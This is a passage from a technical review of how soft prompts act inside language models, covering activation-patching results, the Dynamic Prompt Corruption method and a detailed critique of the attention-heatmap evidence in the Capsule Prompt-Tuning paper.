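where $M$ is the score of the wanted answer minus the score of the original one. If the prompt raises $M$ from −4 to 6 and a patch brings it back to −2, then $R$ is 0.8. The table shows the latest layer tested before the final one:

| | Layer | All text tokens | Last text token | Syllogism tokens |
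|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Restoring all the text tokens to their unprompted states removes most of the effect. Chen never patched the soft-prompt positions, so later layers could still attend to them, which may account for some of the remaining effect.

A token's state can matter even if restoring it has almost no effect. The model chooses its answer at the last text token, yet restoring that token's state does almost nothing in two of the models, possibly because the last few layers can read the prompt's influence again from other tokens. The zero for the syllogism tokens is also inconclusive, because other positions may already have taken in the information in those states by layer 35.

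The text also included the instruction, the meaning of the answer labels and the cue for the answer. Chen didn't patch these regions separately, so the important tokens could be in any of them. The broad patch locates the effect in the text as a whole at that depth.

Aleksandrov and colleagues trained a function with about 5.3 million parameters to predict, from the unprompted model's last-layer state alone, the change that a soft prompt would have made. Adding this change as the model generated answers recovered 89% of the gain from prompt tuning and 79% of the gain from prefix-tuning, with no soft prompt present. This result shows that the added change is sufficient for much of the gain. But many different interventions can lead to the same answer, so, as they point out, it doesn't show that the soft prompt works in the same way.

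### Knowing the route doesn't reveal the content

None of these tests shows what the soft prompt encourages the model to do. Response tokens could take information directly from it in the early layers whether it encouraged careful checking, a certain style of algebra or hasty guessing.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the content in the model's output. The tokens that the maths prompt made more likely included "But", "Check" and the question mark, while "So" and "Thus" became less likely. The prompted student seemed to question its intermediate results where the unprompted one stated them and moved on. They then tried asking for that behaviour in words, with instructions at the same place in the text. They measured how much of the teacher–student divergence each version closed on 200 of the teacher's solutions:

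| | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Trained soft prompt | 86.8% |
| Instruction to question and check each result | 2.1% |
| Longer instruction to verify the work | 1.6% |
| Neutral instruction to read carefully and answer | 1.1% |
| Higher reasoning effort | 0.0% |

The soft prompt's untrained starting vectors closed about 2% of the gap, so asking the model to check its work did no better on this measure than putting those vectors in front of the question.

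The comparison slightly favours the soft prompt, because training adjusted it to make the teacher's own solutions more probable, which is close to what the divergence measures. Nobody optimised the wording of the instructions, and better wording might close more of the gap. But "check your work" is clearly not an adequate translation of the 256 vectors, even though it fairly summarises how the output changed.

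Other methods try to get the model itself to describe a soft prompt. Ramati and colleagues copy the soft prompt's internal states into a second run, with text that leads the model to describe a task. They often get accurate descriptions for classification tasks, but they haven't tested whether editing a description and converting it back into a soft prompt would change the prompt's effect.

### From a map to an intervention

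In one study, a kind of attention map led to a change that improved results. Fan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Complex Reasoning with Dynamic Prompt Corruption*, trained soft prompts of 100 vectors for reasoning tasks and found that the prompts helped on some questions and hurt on others. To find out why, they made maps that weight attention by its gradient. For each layer, the score of a cell is

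$$S = \left|\sum_h A_h \odot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h}\right|$$

where $A_h$ holds the attention weights of head $h$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\odot$ multiplies the two grids cell by cell. As with gradient × input for words, the product estimates how much the loss would change if that weight went to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.04, so a pale cell on the ordinary map can be the brighter one here.

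This is closer to causal influence than a plain attention weight, but it has gaps:

- It estimates the effect of zeroing a weight without rescaling the rest of the row. A soft-prompt position with a value vector of zero always scores zero, even if masking it would send a lot of attention back to the text.
- The sum over heads comes before the absolute value. Two heads with products of 0.3 and −0.3 give a score of zero.
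- The absolute value removes the sign, so a high score doesn't show whether reading the soft prompt helped or hurt.

Fan and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones. In the last layer, the second half of the reasoning had higher average scores for the soft prompt when the answer was wrong. In a separate sample of 100, this pattern was more common when a single soft-prompt vector dominated the scores in the early layers. They concluded that a soft prompt should help the model start reasoning, but later steps should rely on the question and the earlier reasoning.

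That is only a correlation. Reading the prompt late might cause errors, but a model that has already lost its way, or has a harder question, might also read the prompt more. Their method, Dynamic Prompt Corruption, turns the idea into an intervention:

1. Let the model produce a full answer, and compute the last-layer scores from the soft prompt to each reasoning token.
2. Count the tokens in the second half whose score is above the average for the first half. Continue only if their share exceeds a threshold.
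3. Find the soft-prompt vector with the highest total score in the early layers and mask it. In the other vectors, remove the smallest 10% of the entries.
4. Run the question again with the altered soft prompt.

The table shows accuracy with plain prompt tuning and then with the method. GSM8K contains school maths problems, MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions:

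| | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 38.1 → 41.9 | 7.6 → 9.2 | 22.4 → 31.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 → 67.6 | 33.7 → 36.3 | 38.5 → 42.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5 → 51.1 | 15.0 → 16.4 | 28.7 → 31.9 |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 1.4 to 8.7 points and by 3.2 on average. The abstract reports gains of 4 to 8%, but only two of the nine reach 4 points. The paper also gives two different starting accuracies for Llama 3 on AQuA, 33.7 in the text and 38.5 in the table, so the gain is either 8.8 points or 4.0.

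The controls on Llama 3 8B are more informative than the headline gains:

| | GSM8K | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt tuning | 65.5 | 33.7 | 38.5 |
| Corrupt a random position | 51.3 | 32.3 | 39.3 |
| Corrupt the high-scoring position on every question | 65.8 | 34.2 | 39.9 |
| Full method | 67.6 | 36.3 | 42.5 |

On GSM8K, corrupting a prompt vector at a random position lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, while corrupting the high-scoring one on every question did not lower it. So the score did identify a vector that the model could do without on average, which is odd for the vector with the highest estimated influence. The vector may have helped on about as many questions as it hurt, or the score may partly have picked out something like an attention sink. Counting the answers that corruption repaired and those it broke would help distinguish these explanations.

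Corrupting the prompt only on chosen questions added another 1.8 to 2.6 points over corrupting it every time, so the last-layer scores carried some information about where the change would help. But Fan and colleagues chose the thresholds after studying many examples, and their controls don't include other ways of picking questions, such as low confidence in the answer, so it's unclear how much of the benefit is specific to attention.

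The intervention alters the soft prompt at the input, which changes the question's states and every step of the reasoning, so the gains don't show that attention to the prompt late in the reasoning caused the errors. A closer test would keep the prompt intact and mask it only from the second half of the reasoning, and only in the deep layers. If that corrected the same answers, the explanation based on the attention map would be much more convincing. The explanation probably wouldn't hold for every soft prompt, since the maths prompt of Zhang and colleagues gets most of its effect from response tokens that attend to it, although mainly in early layers.

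## Checking a published claim that soft prompts attend mostly to themselves

*All You Need is One*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, uses attention heatmaps to explain why one kind of soft prompt works better than another. They first examine deep prompt tuning on T5-Base, a 220-million-parameter model. They conclude from the heatmaps that soft prompts "primarily attend to each other" and attend little to the input tokens that matter. They then try a token that holds the average of the text's own vectors. This token attends to the important input tokens, and the input tokens attend to it. They call such a token an "attention anchor".

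Their method, Capsule Prompt-Tuning, puts one token of this kind, the capsule, in front of the text at every layer:

$$S^i = p^i + \text{Mean}(\underline{S}^{i-1}, H^{i-1})$$

Here $p^i$ is a learned vector, $H^{i-1}$ holds the text tokens' states after the previous layer, and $\underline{S}^{i-1}$ is the capsule's state after that layer. In the first layer, the average covers only the text's embeddings. On T5-Base, the method trains about 9,000 parameters, or 0.004% of the model's size.

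In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues write that the capsule strengthens the interplay with input tokens and "thereby achieves superior performance". The whole explanation therefore combines four claims:

- soft prompts attend mainly to each other;
- the capsule attends to important input tokens;
- input tokens attend strongly to the capsule;
- this attention makes the model more accurate.

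The main evidence is a set of attention heatmaps from T5-Base's encoder, averaged over all heads and layers. One comparison uses the validation set of RTE, a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It shows the model's attention with ten soft-prompt vectors per layer, then with the averaged token placed in front of them. Another compares the capsule with a single ordinary soft-prompt vector per layer, on RTE and a similar task called CB.

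### Which rows can affect the answer

Liu and colleagues write deep prompt tuning as $H^i = L_i(P^i, H^{i-1})$ and discard each layer's outputs at the soft-prompt positions. The attention rows for those positions, which are the evidence for the first claim, therefore have no effect on anything the model computes afterwards. The paper mentions that these outputs are discarded, but as a reason why soft prompts stay detached from the structure of the input.

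Three of the same researchers had already worked on *APrompt* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2023), which explains that soft-prompt positions need no queries, and so no rows in the attention map, because the next layer uses only the text tokens. Wang, Mao and colleagues also removed the prompt rows from T5-Large by replacing its trained soft prompts with fixed keys and values computed from them. The scores were identical on all three tasks, including 88.41 on CB and 83.65 on BoolQ. Identical scores are weaker evidence than identical outputs, but they are what we would expect if the rows had no effect.

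If the soft prompts' queries never influence the output, training can reduce the loss only through their keys and values, and any pattern in their rows of the attention map is a by-product. The soft prompts may indeed attend to each other, but that isn't a failure to adapt to the input, because attending to the text would not have changed the answer. An untrained soft prompt of the same length might well produce a similar map. T5 also adds a position-dependent term to every attention score, which could favour neighbouring positions, and the soft-prompt positions are adjacent. Liu and colleagues don't show a map of an untrained prompt, so we can't tell how much of the pattern comes from training.

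The capsule's row is different because its output enters the average that forms the next capsule. With 60 text tokens, though, that output makes up only 1/61 of the average, or 1.6%. The rest comes straight from the text tokens, whatever the capsule attended to. The capsule's output could count for more if its vector were much longer than the others, as often happens at attention sinks. Otherwise, the capsule gets most of its information about the input from the averaging and very little from its own attention.

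### An averaged token resembles the text by construction

Liu and colleagues say in the appendix that they analysed "attention logits", which are scores rather than softmax weights. They say this when discussing individual layers, but the remark also covers their Llama maps. The main text describes the averaged token as receiving "positive attention", which distinguishes it from other tokens only if the numbers are scores, because softmax weights are never negative. So the heatmaps probably all show scores. A positive score has no special meaning, because scores have no fixed zero point.

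Using scores creates a further problem for the second claim. Suppose a token's vector is the plain average of the vectors of $n$ text tokens. Queries are a linear function of the vectors, so, leaving out normalisation and position, its score for any position $j$ is

$$s_{\text{avg},j} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

The averaged token's row is the average of the text tokens' rows. If three text tokens have scores of 4, 3 and 2 for the colon, the averaged token has a score of 3. This would hold in a model with random weights, so it can't be evidence that the token picks out something important. In T5 the match is only approximate, because the model normalises each vector and adds the position term, and the capsule also includes a learned vector. But Liu and colleagues describe this kind of match in single heads. Where the text attends strongly to ":" in one head and to the name "Dan"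 in another, the averaged token does too.

Similar algebra applies to the third claim. A text token's score for the averaged token is roughly the average of its scores for the whole text. Averaging different vectors tends to produce a short vector. Normalisation then stretches it to the standard length, which scales up its scores. If the text's scores are positive on average, that alone could make the column stand out. An ordinary learned vector has no such built-in connection to the text.

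A simple control would be to build the token from a different example's text. If the attention maps look much the same, the pattern doesn't depend on information about the particular input.

### What the averaged scores can rank

Averaged scores can be used to compare columns within a row. A score is the logarithm of a weight plus a number shared by the whole row, so averaging the scores ranks the columns by the geometric mean of their weights. The map with ten soft prompts and the averaged token has both in the same rows. If the averaged token has a higher average score than the soft prompts in the text tokens' rows, the geometric mean of its weights is also higher.

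A geometric mean can hide a head that attends strongly to the soft prompt. Suppose that in a layer with 12 heads, one head gives a soft prompt a weight of 0.9 and the others give it 0.001, while every head gives the averaged token 0.02:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt | 0.076 | 0.0018 |
| Averaged token | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The averaged token would look brighter on a score map, although the soft prompt receives almost four times as much attention in total.

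The comparison between the capsule and a single soft-prompt vector is weaker because the two come from different models whose scores are on different scales. Converting each head's scores to weights before averaging would put them on the same scale.

The highlighted input tokens raise another doubt. Liu and colleagues define structurally important tokens as ones that carry essential meaning, such as named entities, but the tokens highlighted in their averaged RTE maps are an opening marker and template words such as "sentence" and ":". Averaging over examples favours these tokens, and they can't by themselves distinguish one input from another. In later layers their positions may hold information from the rest of the text, but the maps don't show whether they do. Liu and colleagues warn that the method may not extend easily to images, because images lack a fixed template for the capsule to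 attend to.

Strong attention from every text token could also mean that the capsule has become an attention sink. Liu and colleagues treat this similarity as support, since earlier work found that sinks can help a model. But a sink helps by absorbing attention while adding little, whereas an anchor is supposed to spread guidance through the text. Measuring the length of the capsule's value vectors, and how much the capsule changes each head's output, would help to show whether it is a sink or an anchor. The paper cites the study by Kobayashi and colleagues that introduced a correction for vector length, but doesn't apply that correction.

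### The maps and the scores

Liu and colleagues also tested a version with no learned vector, in which the average of the input is the whole prompt. They report that the anchor pattern persists. The table compares this version with a single learned vector per layer, with the full capsule, and with P-Tuning v2, which uses many ordinary soft-prompt vectors. WiC asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and COPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect:

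| T5-Base | BoolQ | CB | COPA | RTE | WiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input average only, no training | 77.25 | 82.86 | 52.00 | 65.70 | 65.36 |
| One learned vector per layer | 76.51 | 87.31 | 58.00 | 76.90 | 63.80 |
| Capsule | 79.54 | 94.16 | 64.33 | 79.78 | 66.77 |
| P-Tuning v2 | 80.81 | 90.23 | 61.28 | 81.98 | 67.56 |

The input-only token has the anchor pattern but does worse than the single learned vector on three of the five tasks, including by 11.2 points on RTE. So the pattern alone isn't enough for high accuracy. The comparison is uneven, though, because the input-only token was untrained. The anchor might still help when combined with a learned vector.

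The input-only token's better results on BoolQ and WiC are also hard to interpret, because T5-Base had already been trained on both tasks. Hugging Face's description of the model lists them among its training data, along with CB, COPA and RTE. Liu and colleagues take the results as a sign that the token can guide the model without any training. But SadraeiJavaeri, McHardy and colleagues (2024) warn in *SuperPos-Prompt* that prompt comparisons on the original T5 can mislead, since the prompt only has to bring out knowledge the model already has. For this reason they used a later version, T5 v1.1, as Lester and colleagues had done. The 220 million parameters that Liu and colleagues report fit the original T5-Base, since the v1.1 base model has about 248 million.

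The missing baseline is T5-Base with no prompt. The input-only token adds nothing on BoolQ if that baseline scores about 77, but has a large effect if it scores 60. The input format could also matter, because Lester and colleagues left the task's name out of the input, and including it might be enough to make the original T5 do a task it was trained on.

P-Tuning v2 has none of the supposed benefits of an anchor, yet it scores higher than the capsule on BoolQ, RTE and WiC. The capsule scores higher on CB, COPA and MultiRC, and its average is slightly higher, at 77.51 against 76.94. The tasks split the same way on T5-Large. These results show that soft prompts can work very well even if they attend mainly to each other, but they aren't a fair comparison of the two designs because P-Tuning v2 uses over a hundred times as many learned parameters.

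Small gaps between rows of the published comparison deserve little weight. The P-Tuning v2 scores for T5-Base come from *APrompt*, where Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, while Liu and colleagues averaged three of their own. The comparison also lists SuperPos-Prompt under T5-Base, although SadraeiJavaeri and colleagues obtained those scores with T5 v1.1. On COPA, ordinary prompt tuning of T5-Large scores 57.50 in Liu and colleagues' table and 82.67 in *APrompt*, a gap of 25 points for nominally the same method and model. The test sets are also small, and CB's has fewer than 60 examples, so a single answer changes accuracy by nearly 2 points. *SMoP* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2023), whose input format Liu and colleagues follow, reports a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs of its own method on RTE.

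### Llama and the second half of the anchor

The results on Llama 3.2 1B are a good test of the explanation. Llama is a causal model, so a capsule in front of the text can't attend to "sentence", ":" or any other input token. Yet the capsule has its largest advantage over P-Tuning v2 on this model, averaging 67.51 against 61.06. The gain therefore doesn't require the capsule to attend to the input.

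The capsule still receives information about the input through the average. This could be especially useful in a causal model, because averaging the whole text gives every position a rough summary of what comes later, which the causal mask normally hides. That, rather than anchors, might explain part of the gain, though nobody has tested it.

Some of the capsule's advantage may also come from a weak baseline. On BoolQ with Llama, the capsule scores 77.28 and P-Tuning v2 scores 62.48. A model would score about the same as P-Tuning v2 by answering "yes" to every question, so P-Tuning v2's training may have largely failed.

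For CB, Liu and colleagues suggest that concentrated attention on the first token improves performance, since the capsule scores 65.82 and the single soft-prompt vector 62.11. But they also found that attention concentrates on the text's opening marker in both models, so that part of the pattern can't explain the difference in their scores.

### What the paper does establish

Liu and colleagues went further than many papers that rely on an averaged heatmap by showing four separate layers of T5-Base on CB, from first to last, and they report the same contrast in each. They also show individual heads for one example. In two first-layer heads, the text tokens attend to the averaged token, and the name "Dan" in another head is not a template word. These are selected cases, but they make it unlikely that averaging alone created the pattern.

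The third claim also concerns the capsule's column, which can affect the answer. It describes the published attention pattern most worth following up.

The accuracy gains hold regardless of what explains them. In the best comparison, the capsule beats a single learned vector with the same number of learned parameters on all five tasks, by 2.9 to 6.9 points. Three other ways of combining the input with a learned vector averaged between 77.2 and 77.6, close to the capsule's 77.5, so the benefit doesn't depend on one exact design. The method also saves time because it doesn't need a search for the best prompt length. P-Tuning v2 took 8.4 times as long to train when that search was included.

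Liu and colleagues also ran one experiment close to an intervention, in which they added averaged tokens to a model with trained soft prompts, without further training. One token raised accuracy on RTE and COPA, but adding two, three, four or ten gradually lowered it, eventually below the starting level. Adding tokens therefore changes the model's answers. But it changes both the information available to the model and the attention pattern, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Attention maps of the model with ten averaged tokens would be useful, because strong anchors alongside lower accuracy would show that the pattern is a poor guide to performance.

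### Masking experiments that would test the explanation

The most direct test on T5-Base is to stop the capsule from attending to the template words in every layer, while leaving the average and all other attention unchanged. A second run would instead block the capsule's attention to the same number of other input tokens. If the anchor explanation is right, accuracy should drop clearly in the first run and less in the second. If RTE accuracy stays near 79.78 in both runs, the capsule doesn't need to attend to the template words. This result is more likely because the capsule makes up only a small share of the next average. Training new capsules with the mask in place would make the test fairer, since adding a mask after training can disrupt a model for unrelated reasons.

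A good test of whether the strength of the attention matters would lower the capsule's scores just enough to give it the same prompt mass as the single learned vector. The capsule would then hold the same information but receive less attention. A fall in accuracy from 79.78 towards the single vector's 76.90 would be good evidence that the strength matters. Blocking the text tokens from attending to the capsule would be less informative, because it would remove both the learned vector and the input average, so accuracy would probably fall even if the strength of the attention was unimportant.

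Swapping in the average from another example would test whether the model needs information about the particular input. Together with the no-prompt baseline, these runs could separate the effects of attention, input information and T5's earlier training. Liu and colleagues list a public code repository, so other researchers could run these tests.

| Check | Result in this case | Strongest wording the evidence allows |
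|---|---|---|
| Can the prompt's row affect the answer? | No for deep prompt tuning; yes for the capsule, through a small share of the next average | Soft prompts attend mainly to each other, but this has no effect on the answer |
| Does the map show weights? | No, probably scores throughout | Within a row, text tokens tend to score the averaged token above the soft prompts |
| Is the attention informative or idle? | Unknown, with no value lengths or changes in head output | The capsule may spread guidance, act as a sink, or do both |
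| What does the average combine? | All heads, layers and examples, with some separate layers and heads in the appendix | The pattern also appears in four layers and in some heads |
| Which input tokens stand out? | Mostly fixed template words | The capsule gives high scores to the template |
| Does the pattern go with accuracy? | Not consistently; the input-only token has it but trails one learned vector on three of five tasks | The pattern alone doesn't produce high accuracy |
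| Did an experiment change only the attention? | No | Adding the input's average to one learned vector improved accuracy on five tasks, for reasons that remain untested |
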